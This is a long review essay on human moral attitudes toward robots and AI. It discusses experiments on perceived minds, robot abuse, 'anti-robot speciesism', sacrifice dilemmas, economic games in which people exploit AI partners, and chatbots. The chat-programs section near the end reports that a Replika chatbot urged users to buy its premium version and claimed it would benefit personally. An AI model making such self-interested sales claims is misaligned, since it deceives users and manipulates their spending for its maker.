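Later work found a much smaller effect. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* repeated the story about George with 429 people and then, with small changes, with 677 more. Some participants read that George could detect and show emotions, and others that he had no emotional abilities. In the second experiment, participants rated the emotional George's capacity for pain at an average of 2.14 out of 7 when Richardson treated him well and 2.73 when Richardson stabbed him. For the unemotional George, the averages were 1.34 and 1.57. Reading about the cruelty made participants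 rate George's capacity for pain slightly higher, but all four averages were well below the middle of the scale, so most readers were not persuaded that he could suffer.

The attack also left readers' ratings of George's mind as a whole almost unchanged. In the second experiment, the difference was −0.01 points. The researchers divided it into two parts:

total effect = effect through pain + remaining effect

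−0.01 = 0.20 − 0.21

The positive part arises because the attack raised ratings of pain, and readers who rated George's pain higher also saw more of a mind in him. The negative part arises because, among readers who gave the same pain rating, those who had learned of the attack saw less of a mind in him. The first experiment had a similar pattern, with a positive part of 0.13 and a negative part of −0.18.

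The researchers suggest that readers may first see the attacked robot as a victim, and then deny it a mind to justify the harm. The word "dehumanized" in the title comes from this idea. They acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data whether this happened.

The negative part could also appear without anyone denying the robot a mind. Suppose reading about the attack raises everyone's pain rating by half a point and changes nothing else. If two readers both answer 3, the one who read about the attack would otherwise have answered 2.5, so she probably saw less of a mind in robots to begin with. Comparing her with the other reader would make it look as if the attack had lowered how much mind she saw in the robot, even though it hadn't. The evidence for the small increase in perceived pain is therefore stronger than the evidence for dehumanization.

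Other experiments suggest that visible injury may matter more than cruelty. Küster and Swiderska (2020), in *Seeing the mind of robots*, showed 253 people a picture of a human or robotic figure. Its face was either unharmed or badly burned, and someone was either pointing a taser at it or offering it a flower. People attributed more of a mind to the burned figures, but whether the figure faced a taser or a flower made no difference. If people see a mind in a figure because someone is being cruel to it, the taser should have had some effect. The burns may have had an effect because they made viewers think of pain.

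The videos of Boston Dynamics robots did not produce the harm-made mind effect. Viewers thought Spot was less conscious when a person was attacking it than when it was opening a door. This may be because the attacks were tests of the robots' balance and persistence, so viewers could explain them without imagining a cruel attacker and a suffering victim.

Kindness can have a similar effect to harm, though apparently not on onlookers. In *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, 129 people read a story in Japanese about a relative's household robot that had broken down. In the story, either the reader or the relative then repaired the robot or only moved it to the next room. People who imagined repairing the robot themselves thought it more capable of pleasure than did those who imagined moving it. They also granted it more moral rights and were more reluctant to throw it away, but no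 more reluctant to hit it with a bat. The repair had none of these effects when the relative did it. Perhaps people look for someone who benefited from a good deed only when they did it themselves.

### The same violence against a robot and a human

It is hard to tell whether an anger score of 4 out of 7 for a beaten robot is high or low without a human victim for comparison. *The morality of abusing a robot* (Bartneck and Keijsers, 2020) made this comparison using a film studio's parody of Boston Dynamics' videos. In the parody, people bully a robot until it turns on them. The studio had laid a computer-generated robot over a human actor, so the same scenes existed in two versions, one with a robot victim and one with a human victim.

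The analysis covered 127 people, each of whom saw only one version. They watched 14 clips of abuse, including insults, kicks and a shooting, and rated how acceptable the behaviour was on a seven-point scale from "forbidden" to "required". The average rating was 2.40 for the human victim and 2.53 for the robot, which is not a significant difference. Judging by the spread of the answers, the true gap is probably less than 0.4 points.

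People probably do not think shooting a robot is almost as bad as shooting a man. The scale may have hidden a difference because it measures whether people consider an act permissible, not how serious they think it is. Someone could call both murder and smashing a stranger's laptop "unacceptable". The human version may also have looked harmless, since it showed an actor in a tracksuit moving stiffly like a robot. Bartneck and Keijsers excluded 39 people who found the clips unrealistic or had seen them before, and most of those who found them unrealistic had watched the human version. When they included everyone, the gap grew to 0.20 points and came closer to significance.

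Viewers may also have been judging the bullies more than the harm. Readers of the story about George rated Richardson as much less kind and helpful when he stabbed the robot, although they doubted that it felt pain. Kant similarly argued for sparing a faithful old dog because killing it would damage the owner's humanity.

Bartneck and Keijsers favour the robot's humanlike qualities as the explanation for the similar ratings, because viewers did distinguish between the human and the robot in two final clips, where the victim attacked the bullies. Viewers rated fighting back as more acceptable from the human (3.74) than from the robot (2.99), because the robot's response seemed more abusive. But people could object to bullying in general and still be more frightened of a violent robot than of a violent man, so this difference doesn't rule out a judgement about character as the explanation for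 the similar ratings.

The researchers compare the result to common attitudes to animals, which people may own but not mistreat. They cite an experiment by Kahn and colleagues in which children met a humanoid robot called Robovie before an adult shut it in a closet despite its protests. Slightly more than half of the 15-year-olds thought it wrong to hurt the robot by locking it away or eventually crushing it, but fewer than one in ten objected to people owning and selling it. People can apparently want to protect a robot from harm without believing it is an equal.

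### Attacks in public

Some people attack robots in public without being told to by a researcher. David Harris Smith and Frauke Zeller created hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot that travelled across Canada and Europe. In August 2015, soon after it set out across the United States, someone destroyed it in Philadelphia and left it headless. Thousands of people expressed sympathy online, and some apologised to the robot for human cruelty. Küster and colleagues report that Kate Darling, who had studied people's hesitation to strike the toy called Frank, was more surprised by this reaction than by the attack.

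HitchBOT had a plastic bucket for a body, so its human likeness can hardly explain the grief. Its travels had given it a name and a history, and these may have moved people, as the stories about Darling's toy seemed to. Küster and Swiderska mention a similar reaction among soldiers who watched explosions tear apart a robot built to clear mines. They suggest the soldiers had come to see the robot as taking harm on their behalf.

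Earlier in 2015, Boston Dynamics published a video of employees kicking Spot to show how well it kept its balance. Many viewers were outraged. The animal rights group PETA said that kicking a robot was far better than kicking a real dog, but that most reasonable people found even the idea of such violence inappropriate. The company later added a notice to its videos to assure viewers that the treatment did not harm or irritate the robots.

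Other robots have received less sympathy. Bartneck and Keijsers describe how people blocked Robovie's path and kicked it while it worked in places such as shopping centres and train stations. Children abused the robot often enough that researchers in Japan studied how it could escape from them. In a California car park, a drunk man attacked a K5, a wheeled security robot.

Robovie has a head and two arms and the K5 has neither, but people attacked both, so a roughly human shape is evidently not enough to prevent attacks. These incidents cannot show whether that shape makes attacks less likely, because a robot in a busy shopping centre meets thousands of people, including many bored children, while a security robot in a car park at night meets very few. To compare the two, researchers would have to count the people who came close enough to kick each robot but didn't harm it.

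## Robots described as indistinguishable from people

People who watched a robot being kicked could see that it was a machine, which gave them an obvious reason to doubt that it could suffer. Nobody can yet build a robot that passes for a person at close range for long, but researchers can ask people to imagine one. If people protect robots less only because robots are not humanlike enough, they should protect a robot that is indistinguishable from a person as much as they would protect a person.

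*Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, manuscript, March 2025) reports six studies of robots described as indistinguishable from people. It concludes that people would still treat these robots differently from humans and deny that they have minds, partly to favour their own species and partly to feel better about exploiting the robots. Only the last two studies were preregistered.

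### One photograph with two labels

In the first study, 204 people saw either a picture of an existing robot that looked not quite human or a photograph of a person. The researchers told some of those who saw the photograph that it showed an advanced humanoid robot. To make this believable, they had first shown everyone a video of one of the most lifelike robot heads. Participants then rated how creeped out, uneasy and unnerved they would feel with the person or robot, and the researchers turned the answers into a comfort score.

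In the second study, 301 people saw one of three pharmacy employees: a woman in a photograph, the same woman in the same photograph but described as a robot, or an existing android called Erica. They rated how comfortable they would be shopping there and how much the employee seemed to have consciousness and a soul. The table gives the average scores out of 10.

| | Existing robot | Person presented as a robot | Person presented as a human |
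|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort (first study) | 4.30 | 5.67 | 7.01 |
| Comfort in the pharmacy | 3.92 | 5.35 | 9.11 |
| Consciousness and soul | 0.90 | 1.68 | 8.60 |

Replacing Erica with a photograph of a real woman raised the rating for consciousness and soul by only 0.78 points. Telling people that the woman was human raised it by another 6.92 points. In the experiments with blended faces, viewers began to see a mind when a face was about two-thirds human. The woman's face was entirely human, but people saw almost no mind in it when they believed it belonged to a robot. A threshold in appearance therefore seems to matter only when viewers have no other information.

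The label had less influence on comfort. In the first study, improving the robots' appearance closed about half the gap in comfort between existing robots and humans. Comfort is also a poor measure of moral protection. A customer may want a human pharmacist simply because mistakes with medicine are dangerous.

### Biology and species preference

Before the experiments, the researchers interviewed people about perfectly humanlike robots. Most preferred humans, even after being assured that the robots would be indistinguishable in every way. When pressed for a reason, many said that being a living organism has value in itself, or that robots lack things such as consciousness, a soul and empathy.

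De Freitas and colleagues explain this through essentialism, the belief that members of a species share a hidden inner nature. A perfect robot would lack that nature, just as an exact copy of a painting lacks something people value in the original. They also cite an earlier finding by Caviola and colleagues that people show more moral concern for humans with severe mental disabilities than for more intelligent monkeys, so their concern seems to depend partly on species and not only on mental ability.

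The third study tested the role of biology with 201 people and another photograph of a woman, described as an employee in a health shop. Those who read that she was a robot gave her 0.95 out of 10 for being a living, biological being, compared with 7.62 when she was described as human. They also rated her lower on consciousness, soul, empathy and ability to experience meaning (1.72 against 7.01) and rated the shop's service lower (5.27 against 6.83). The data only just fitted a statistical model in which seeming non-biological makes the robot seem mindless, which in turn lowers the service rating. The estimated effect along this path was 1.07 points, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 2.33.

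This test is weak because the researchers varied the label but measured beliefs about biology without varying them separately. Anyone who hears that the woman is a robot will probably change their answers about both life and consciousness, so the answers would be related even if neither belief affected the other. A stronger test would compare a metal robot with one grown from living tissue, like the androids in Dick's novel, which bounty hunters kill even though they are living organisms. Oddly, an ordinary woman scored only 7.62 for being alive and biological, perhaps because some participants suspected a trick or answered carelessly.

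The fifth study measured attitudes more directly by asking participants, two days before they saw any pictures, how far they agreed with statements such as "Humans should always have the right to use robots however they want to." The 610 people in the analysis gave a shop with a human employee an average rating of 6.44 and one with a perfectly humanlike robot 5.67. About 65 per cent of participants scored above 4.4 for speciesism, and this group rated the shop with the robot 1.27 points lower than the one with the human. Among the rest, the difference was not significant.

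This is good evidence that general attitudes to robots shape how people judge a robot indistinguishable from a person. It is less clear that these attitudes reflect a preference for the human species. Someone who is sure that no machine can feel would also agree that people may use robots however they want. That person would score as a speciesist on the questionnaire, but might readily grant rights to an alien or a robot that they believed could suffer.

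### Learning the truth afterwards

Another group in the fifth study first judged the employee believing she was human. The researchers then revealed that she was a robot and asked the same questions again. Their second answers averaged 5.53, almost the same as the 5.67 from people who had known from the start, so the robot gained no lasting advantage from having passed for human.

The android Luba Luft is killed when she is discovered, but in this study discovery lowered the robot's rating as a shop assistant by less than one point out of ten. The participants had only seen a photograph and answered a few questions about it, while the woman in Danaher's example can weigh twenty years of marriage against the news that her husband is not human.

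Speciesism scores made no difference in the group that learned late that the robot was not a person. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people in this group may have resented the deception regardless of what they thought of robots. But resentment should also have made the robot's average clearly lower in this group than in the group that knew from the start, and the difference was small.

### Prejudice or reasonable doubt

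De Freitas and colleagues call it irrational to deny minds to perfect robots. This assumes that a rational person would think such a robot has the same mind as a human, but whether they would depends on what they know about it. Participants in the pharmacy study read only that the robot could help customers, answer questions and work as a cashier. None of these abilities requires feeling, so a low rating for consciousness is unsurprising.

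Participants in the third study read a stronger description, in which the robots would be indistinguishable from humans "in every way". But the explanation that followed covered only how the robots would look, move, converse and work. A philosophical zombie would match humans in all of these and feel nothing. A participant could therefore accept the whole description and still doubt that the robots were conscious, without being biased towards humans.

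Biology can also matter as evidence, even if it has no moral value of its own. As with the robot that engineers train to cry out, humanlike behaviour is weaker evidence of feeling in a machine than in a person. This justifies more doubt about the robot's feelings than about a human's, but not certainty that the robot feels nothing.

Asking about a soul makes the ratings harder to interpret. Someone who believes that God gives souls only to humans would rate any robot at zero, regardless of what it could feel. The researchers averaged the answers about souls with those about consciousness, so the rating of 1.68 mixes religious belief with a judgement about the robot's mind.

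The fourth study is the best evidence that beliefs about minds matter in their own right. The researchers showed 200 people one of two videos, in which a professor argued either that robots could have a conscious mind or that they could not. Participants then wrote why the arguments were probably true. Belief in conscious robots averaged 6.36 out of 10 after the first video and 3.02 after the second. Those who saw the first video were also more comfortable with the idea of Erica working in a shop (5.11 against 3.88) and more interested in having her as a companion (3.50 against 1.87).

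The lecture on consciousness changed people's responses noticeably, which suggests that they don't reject robots simply for belonging to the wrong category. The study's method may have produced part of this effect, because people who have just defended a view in writing may feel obliged to answer consistently. The result also conflicts with Gray and Wegner's finding that a supercomputer with feelings unnerves people. Perhaps a human face like Erica's leads people to expect a mind, and they find her more disturbing without one.

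In the fourth study, participants also chose where the researchers would donate a dollar on their behalf. Half of those who had seen the video in favour of conscious robots chose the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Robots, compared with 40 per cent of the others. The difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had described the society, despite its name, as working to advance humanlike robots, so even a large difference would not have shown that participants wanted to protect robots.

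### Robots that die in mines

The idea that people deny minds for convenience comes from research on eating meat. Many people love animals and also eat them, and this conflict causes cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs. They can reduce it by believing that the animals they eat cannot suffer much. De Freitas and colleagues cite an experiment by Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011), in which people thought kangaroos were less capable of suffering if the researchers called them food animals. By the same logic, people should see less of a mind in robots when they learn that the robots do deadly work.

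The sixth study tested this prediction and is the only one whose main outcome was participants' views on what people owe the robots. All 519 people in the analysis read about a robot that was indistinguishable from humans "both physically and mentally", then watched a computer-generated person introduce itself as that robot. One group learned nothing more. Another read that the robots' parts wear out over time until the robots die. The third read that people send the robots to places too dangerous for humans, such as radioactive mines, where radiation kills the robots early.

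Participants then rated whether the robot could understand that someone was harming it, grasp the significance of damage to its body and contemplate its own existence. The questions on moral concern asked whether it would be wrong to harm the robot, let it die, exploit it or force it to act against its will. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

| | No further information | Robots wear out | Robots die in mines |
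|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of harm | 47.21 | 48.58 | 40.05 |
| Moral concern | 51.14 | 49.49 | 35.32 |

Reading that the robots would eventually wear out and die made no significant difference to either score. Both scores were lower for robots in the mines, so the cause was something about the work and not the mere mention of death. These lower scores fit the idea that people deny minds for convenience, but the evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence that moral concern fell. In the researchers' analysis, lower ratings for understanding account for 4.17 points of the 15.82-point difference in moral concern between the first and third groups, or about a quarter, so most of the difference must have another cause.

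One possible explanation is that people believe humans would otherwise do the work. Someone who would rather lose a robot than a miner may see less wrong in letting the robot die, without changing their view of what it understands. Unlike meat eaters, who gain a meal, participants gained nothing from the mines, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone felt uncomfortable. The questions about understanding did not cover pain, so they could have missed a change in how much people thought the robot would suffer.

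A larger gap is that nobody in the sixth study read about humans who die in mines. Concern might also fall for human miners or soldiers if people came to see their deaths as necessary to provide something society needs. The fall would then reflect how people treat anyone whose sacrifice is useful. The study therefore shows that deadly work lowers concern for robots, but not that the effect is specific to robots.

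Participants in the first group had read that the robot matched a human in body and mind, yet their moral concern for it averaged only 51 out of 100. The reported effect size implies a standard deviation of about 28 points, close to what would result if answers were spread evenly over the whole scale. Some participants apparently gave the robot nearly full protection and others almost none.

In the story about George, cruelty slightly raised readers' ratings of the robot's pain, whereas the mines lowered ratings of what robots understand. The difference in questions may be enough to explain this. The stories also place the blame differently. Readers can easily take George's side against one spiteful attacker, but the mines benefit society as a whole, so they are less comfortable to condemn.

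Whatever explains the ratings, convenience is a bad reason to deny protection. Suppose a factory makes two identical robots and sends one to a hotel and the other to a mine. If the first can suffer, so can the second, because a robot's capacity to suffer doesn't depend on where it is sent. It was similarly convenient for the managers in *R.U.R.* to treat their robots' gnashing of teeth as a mechanical fault. Biological origin is a better reason, because it can bear on whether a being feels anything.

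### A threat to what makes humans distinct

People may also resist perfect copies because they make humans seem less special. *Blurring human-machine distinctions* (Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten, 2016) bases this idea on research into human groups suggesting that people want their own group to be clearly different from others. It compares an android with an impostor, someone who claims to belong to a group without meeting its criteria. Groups tend to react harshly when they discover an impostor.

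In the first study, 182 Italians saw photographs of mechanical robots, humanoids or androids and rated the damage that such robots could do to humans and human identity. The ratings rose with human likeness, from 2.19 out of 7 for mechanical robots to 2.62 for humanoids and 3.23 for androids. The robots' humanlike appearance statistically explained the rise, but the degree to which people thought they had minds did not.

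The second study asked 51 psychology students, all but two of them women, about all three types. The students again rated androids the most damaging (4.16, against 3.08 for humanoids and 2.78 for mechanical robots) and thought they blurred the line between humans and machines the most (4.47, against 2.72 and 1.73). As the researchers predicted, the blurring accounted for part of the difference in perceived damage. However, a person who fears androids for some other reason might also be quicker to agree that they blur the line.

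The questions about "damage" covered whether the robot lessened the value of human existence, whether people could use it for evil, and whether it would soon control humans, but not whether people may hurt it. People who see androids as a danger may well be less inclined to protect them, as Piazza and colleagues found with harmful animals. In Shin's experiment, however, an android that made students uneasy received no less moral care than a plainly mechanical robot.

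The fourth study in *Anti-Robot Speciesism* also counts against a simple link between this threat and rejection. The video in favour of conscious robots made people feel more strongly that robots blur the line between humans and machines (5.06 against 4.08 out of 10), but it also made them more comfortable with robots. A threatened sense of uniqueness needn't lead to cruelty, either. Ferrari and colleagues suggest that a visible mark, such as a tattoo or special clothing, might help preserve the distinction, though they doubt it would be enough.

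### Sacrificing a robot to save people

In *Saving the robot or the human?*, Nijssen, Müller and colleagues (2019) gave people an imaginary dilemma in which they could sacrifice one individual to save a group of injured humans. The individual was a human, a humanlike robot or an obviously mechanical robot. Some participants first read a neutral story about the robot, while others read one that gave it human qualities.

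According to The NESS's *Caring About Robots* (2019), a blog post about the research, participants were less willing to sacrifice a robot if it looked human or if the story had humanised it. A second experiment compared stories about a robot's feelings with stories about its ability to act on its own initiative, and the stories about feelings had the larger effect. Gray and colleagues' survey of mind perception had a similar result.

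The NESS reports that, overall, participants still sacrificed robots more often than people, although some refused to sacrifice a robot even to save human lives. LMU's press release, *Robot saved, people take the hit* (2019), makes the result sound more dramatic. It states that many participants were ready to sacrifice the injured humans once they had heard about the robot's emotions. The Outline, an online magazine, called the same headline an overstatement when Science Daily used it.

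Participants may have refused to sacrifice the robot without valuing it above the injured people. Many people refuse to kill one human to save several others because they think it wrong to use someone in that way, even though they don't think one life is worth more than several. Some participants may have extended the same protection to the robot, and others may have wanted no part in the decision.

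In IO+'s *A ‘sweet’ robot?*, Nijssen later gave a similar account of her doctoral research. She says a robot's appearance matters less than the feelings people see in it, although adults were more inclined to save a robot that looked human. But when participants imagined that their own lives depended on a robot, they trusted it less if it looked human.

In the studies of perfect robots, De Freitas and colleagues mostly left participants to decide whether an indistinguishable robot had feelings, and participants mostly decided that it did not. The stories in Nijssen's dilemma described the robot as having feelings, and people then protected it more. Together, the results suggest that many people withhold protection from robots because they doubt that robots feel, and would protect them more if they lost that doubt. The remaining gap between robots and humans could reflect a preference for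 humans, or some readers may not have believed the stories.

*Sacrificing the One for the Many* (2020), a conference presentation, reported a similar experiment comparing a human, a dog and a human-looking robot in two dilemmas. Humanising descriptions made no significant difference. Participants sacrificed the robot more often than the human, but spared the dog about as often as the human.

The presentation's abstract concludes that participants drew the line between living and non-living beings. If they had been loyal to their own species, they should have sacrificed the dog more readily than the human. Being alive can hardly be enough, though, because few people would let someone die to save a tree. Most people accept that dogs can also feel pain. To find out whether being alive or feeling pain protected the dog, researchers would have to add a living thing that feels nothing and a robot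 that participants firmly believe can suffer.

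## Artificial agents without a body: economic games and chat programs

People see almost no mind in an entirely human face if they believe it belongs to a robot. An artificial agent in an economic game has no face, and participants know it only from a sentence on a screen and the choices it makes. These games measure moral inhibition as the amount of money a person gives up to avoid taking advantage of a partner. Researchers can then ask those who did take advantage how guilty they feel.

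### What exploiting a partner earns

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect, at the same time and without communicating. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) used the payoffs below, with each point worth two cents. The first number in each cell is the participant's payoff and the second is the partner's.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
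|---|---|---|
| Participant cooperates | 70, 70 | 0, 100 |
| Participant defects | 100, 0 | 30, 30 |

Whatever the partner does, the participant earns 30 points more by defecting. But if both players defect, they get 30 points each instead of the 70 they would each get by cooperating. A participant who defects against a cooperative partner gains 60 cents and costs the partner $1.40.

People may also defect out of mistrust, because they expect their partner to defect and don't want to end up with nothing. To distinguish this from exploitation, Karpus and colleagues asked participants to predict what their partner would do.

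The 201 Americans who played this game online knew whether their partner was an anonymous human or an AI. The researchers described the AI as designed to respond to outcomes much as people do, and it cooperated as often as the human players had. Neither partner had a visible face or body, so the two differed only in what participants believed about them.

Participants expected similar behaviour from a human and the AI. Fifty-nine per cent predicted that a human would cooperate, and 52 per cent that the AI would. Among those who predicted cooperation, 71 per cent cooperated with the human but only 54 per cent with the AI. This difference was only just significant on a one-sided test.

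The Trust game gave much stronger evidence. The first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player choose between 70 points each and 100 points for themselves with nothing for the first player. When the second player chooses, they already know that the first has cooperated, so mistrust cannot explain a selfish choice. The table shows the percentage of participants who cooperated in this and the other games.

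| Game | Human partner | AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (second player) | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Reciprocity (last move) | 43% | 22% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |

Chicken resembles the prisoner's dilemma, except that both players get nothing if both defect. In Reciprocity, the partner takes a risk for the participant's sake with no chance of earning more. The participant then decides whether to split two dollars equally or keep it all.

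The Stag Hunt tests whether people just want to beat machines. A participant who defects against a cooperative partner leaves that partner with nothing, but also halves their own earnings, from 100 points to 50. Defection rates did not differ significantly between human and AI partners, so people seem to have exploited the AI for profit rather than to win.

Karpus and colleagues also doubt that people treat machines as they treat human outsiders. In earlier research with the same games, people cooperated less with members of other groups because they expected less cooperation from them. In their study, participants expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a human but still exploited it.

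De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch, in *Social Categorization and Cooperation between Humans and Computers*, also found that people gave more money to a human than to a computer. *The art of compensation* cites a review of more than 90 experiments with computer players, which concluded that people play more selfishly when some of the other players are artificial.

Even so, a third of the second players in the Trust game gave up 60 cents to be fair to an AI with no face, voice or body. Three-quarters were fair to an anonymous human, who was just as invisible. Restraint evidently doesn't require a human appearance, but believing the partner is human can more than double the share of players who show it.

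### Guilt in the United States and Japan

*People Dont Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines* (De Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2016) supports the claim in its title with results from the Reciprocity game, in which participants who kept all the money felt significantly less guilty when their partner was an AI.

The pattern may not hold in every country. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the Trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the earlier American participants.

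| | Human partner | AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (second player), United States | 75% | 34% |
| Trust (second player), Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |

Participants who had exploited a cooperative partner rated their guilt on a scale from 0 to 6. Americans averaged 1.5 after exploiting a human and 0.7 after exploiting an AI. Japanese participants averaged 2.5 after exploiting an AI and about the same after exploiting a human.

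Guilt of 1.5 out of 6 is low even for a human victim, probably because the people most prone to guilt had cooperated and so never answered the question. The American difference is more striking given this selection, because more people exploited the AI than exploited a human. Those who exploited the AI presumably included some who would have treated a human fairly, yet as a group they reported less guilt.

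The tendency to exploit machines more than humans seems weaker in Japan, but the results do not rule it out there. Across both games combined, 69 per cent of the relevant Japanese participants cooperated with humans and 61 per cent with AI, and the study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of that size. The evidence that the tendency is weaker in Japan comes mainly from the Trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, the difference between the countries was not significant.

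The Japanese participants played in the summer of 2021, during the pandemic, when people may have been more cooperative. This probably doesn't explain the result, because Americans who played the Trust game during the pandemic still exploited the AI.

Karpus and colleagues cite research in which people in Japan were more likely than Americans to believe that robots can feel fear, pleasure and pain. That belief would explain the guilt, but Karpus and colleagues call this explanation speculative. Japanese participants may instead have worried more about their reputation, or imagined a person who would receive the AI's money.

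### Whether a machine loses anything

One objection to reading these results as weak restraint is that the AI had nothing to lose. It could not spend its points, and in the games that the researchers compared across countries, nobody else received money for them. A participant who took the extra 60 cents left no one worse off, so feeling no guilt may have been a correct response. On this view, the people who cooperated with the AI gave up money without benefiting anyone.

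Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, tested this by varying who received the machine's money. 899 Americans each made 30 choices between a division of money that favoured themselves and a less selfish one. The researchers picked one choice at random and paid it out. The table shows how often participants chose the less selfish division.

| Partner | Who receives the partner's money | Less selfish choices |
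|---|---|---|
| Human | The partner | 29.9% |
| Machine | Another participant | 24.3% |
| Machine | The machine's programmer | 23.5% |
| Machine | Participants are not told | 14.5% |
| Machine | The machine "earns" it | 13.4% |
| Machine | Nobody | 9.4% |

People were about 20 percentage points less generous to a machine whose money went to nobody than to a human partner. Naming a human recipient for the machine's money reduced the gap to about six points. Most of the drop in this experiment therefore came from the absence of anyone who would benefit. The remaining gap suggests that people are also a little less generous to a human when the money goes through a machine.

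The researchers also estimated how much of their own money people would give up to benefit the partner. For a participant who is already better off than the partner, and leaving aside any return of past kindness, their model reduces to this formula:

value of an outcome = (1 − β) × own money + β × partner's money

Here β is the weight a participant gives to the partner's money. It was 0.35 with a human partner, so an extra pound for the partner adds 0.35 to the value, while each pound the participant gives up subtracts 0.65. The participant should therefore be willing to pay up to 0.35/0.65 of a pound, or a little over 50 pence, to give the partner a pound. The figure was just over 30 pence when the partner was a machine that passed its money to a human, and close to nothing when no human benefited.

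This largely supports the objection. Games in which the machine's points are worthless to everyone are weak evidence of how people would treat an AI they believed they could hurt. But the objection does not explain every result. In one of Karpus and colleagues' follow-up experiments, participants read that the AI earned money for the institution it represented, and they were still keen to exploit it in the Trust game. They may have cared little whether an institution lost a dollar, though.

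People may also choose to believe that nobody loses. Among the participants who were not told where the machine's money went, 42 per cent said afterwards that nobody received it. When von Schenk and colleagues showed the same instructions to 150 people who were not playing, only 18 per cent said so. The players had a motive to say this, because it made a selfish choice look harmless. But they had also spent longer thinking about the game, so some may have reached their answer honestly.

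Exploitation does not always involve losing money. *The exploitation argument against artificial companionship* discusses "carebots", machines that people would build to befriend those who need company. It argues that this could wrong the carebot itself, partly because of how it affects the carebot's freedom. The argument matters only if the machine can be wronged, and this is more likely to be true of a carebot that can truly befriend someone than of a program that picks between two options in a game.

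### Which features people care about

The game experiments changed only the label on the partner. In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) compared eleven features of imaginary AIs in a single experiment. They showed 1,163 Americans descriptions of two AIs and asked which would be more morally wrong to harm. Each person made 13 such choices, and the descriptions that person saw covered the same seven of the eleven features every time.

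This method, a conjoint experiment, isolates the effect of each feature by setting its level at random. One being might have a human-like body, express no emotions and cooperate somewhat, while the other has no body, expresses emotions to a great extent and does not cooperate. A single choice between them cannot show which feature mattered. But across about 30,000 descriptions, the beings with human-like bodies are on average just as emotional, cooperative and intelligent as those without bodies, so if people choose them more often, the body must be the reason.

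The table shows the increase, in percentage points, in the chance that participants chose a being with each feature over one without it. For the two rows about bodies, the comparison is with a being that has no physical body.

| Feature | "Somewhat" | "To a great extent" |
|---|---|---|
| Moral judgment | 11.3 | 23.7 |
| Expressing emotions | 10.1 | 22.1 |
| Recognising emotions | 10.9 | 18.4 |
| Cooperation with humans | 9.9 | 17.6 |
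| Avoiding damage | 6.7 | 12.2 |
| Human language | 7.0 | 11.3 |
| Autonomy | 6.2 | 10.6 |
| Robot-like body | – | 6.6 |
| Human-like body | – | 15.9 |

Participants had to choose one being from each pair, so the average chance of being chosen was 50 per cent. They showed a clear but far from universal preference for beings that expressed emotions, choosing very expressive ones about 61 per cent of the time and those with no emotional expression about 39 per cent of the time, an effect of 22.1 points.

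A human-like body mattered, though less than moral judgment or emotional expression. If the effects add up, people would choose a program with no body that expresses emotion slightly more often than an otherwise identical android that doesn't. Reading the word "body" in a table probably affects people less than seeing a body, so the experiment may understate how much appearance matters when people meet a robot.

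Ladak and colleagues suspect that the effect of a body reflects a bias towards human appearance, because the descriptions already included other signs of a mind. But each participant saw only seven features, so a participant whose table left out emotions could have assumed that a being with a human-like body was more likely to have them.

The strong effect of moral judgment is surprising, because moral judgment is a mark of a moral agent, and in Gray and colleagues' survey reluctance to harm correlated more with Experience than with Agency. Trying to avoid damage, which seems more relevant to harm, had only about half the effect. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people see AI as a threat and care about it only if it means well. This fits people's attitudes to harmful animals, and it makes the empathy rule in Dick's novel look like an exaggeration of a common attitude.

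The experiment offers little support for a threshold. Expressing emotions "somewhat" adds 10.1 points and expressing them "to a great extent" adds another 12.0, and the two steps for moral judgment are similarly even. The increase looks steady, but three levels are too few to rule out a threshold, especially in group averages.

Another limitation is that participants who thought it impossible to wrong any machine still had to pick one, so the results rank artificial beings against one another but don't show how many people would protect the highest-ranked one. Choosing also required no sacrifice, unlike being fair to a partner in the Trust game.

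### Chat programs

A chat program can have several of the features that count most in that ranking. It writes fluently, usually cooperates, and can express emotions in words and respond to the user's emotions. It has no body, and people disagree about whether it thinks or feels anything.

Some users do show moral inhibition towards such programs. Ladak and colleagues describe a study of Replika, a companionship chatbot, in which some users felt guilty about causing its "death" by deleting the app, and others about being unable to give their Replika enough emotional support. Americans in the game experiments, by contrast, felt hardly any guilt about exploiting an AI. The Replika users had chosen the program as a companion and had a history with it, whereas the players met their partner only once. People who download a companion app may also be unusually ready to care about one, so their guilt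 is weak evidence about how the general public would feel.

A program's words can also serve its maker's interests. When von Schenk and colleagues asked a newly created Replika whether they should buy its premium version, it encouraged them to and indicated that it would benefit personally. ChatGPT avoided a recommendation and explained that payments did not benefit it personally. People give up more money when they think someone gains from it, so a chatbot's claim to benefit may make them more generous even if the chatbot has no use for the money, just as Nao's plea may work whether or not it is true.

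According to research that Ladak and colleagues cite, people perceive some consciousness in ChatGPT. A small amount of perceived consciousness need not lead to much protection. Ladak and colleagues report that most people do not explicitly count today's AIs among the beings that deserve moral consideration, although many somewhat support protecting AIs from cruel treatment and giving legal rights to sentient AIs. Someone who believes that no AI will ever be sentient can easily support such rights. These findings date from 2024 or earlier, and chat programs have become much more capable since.

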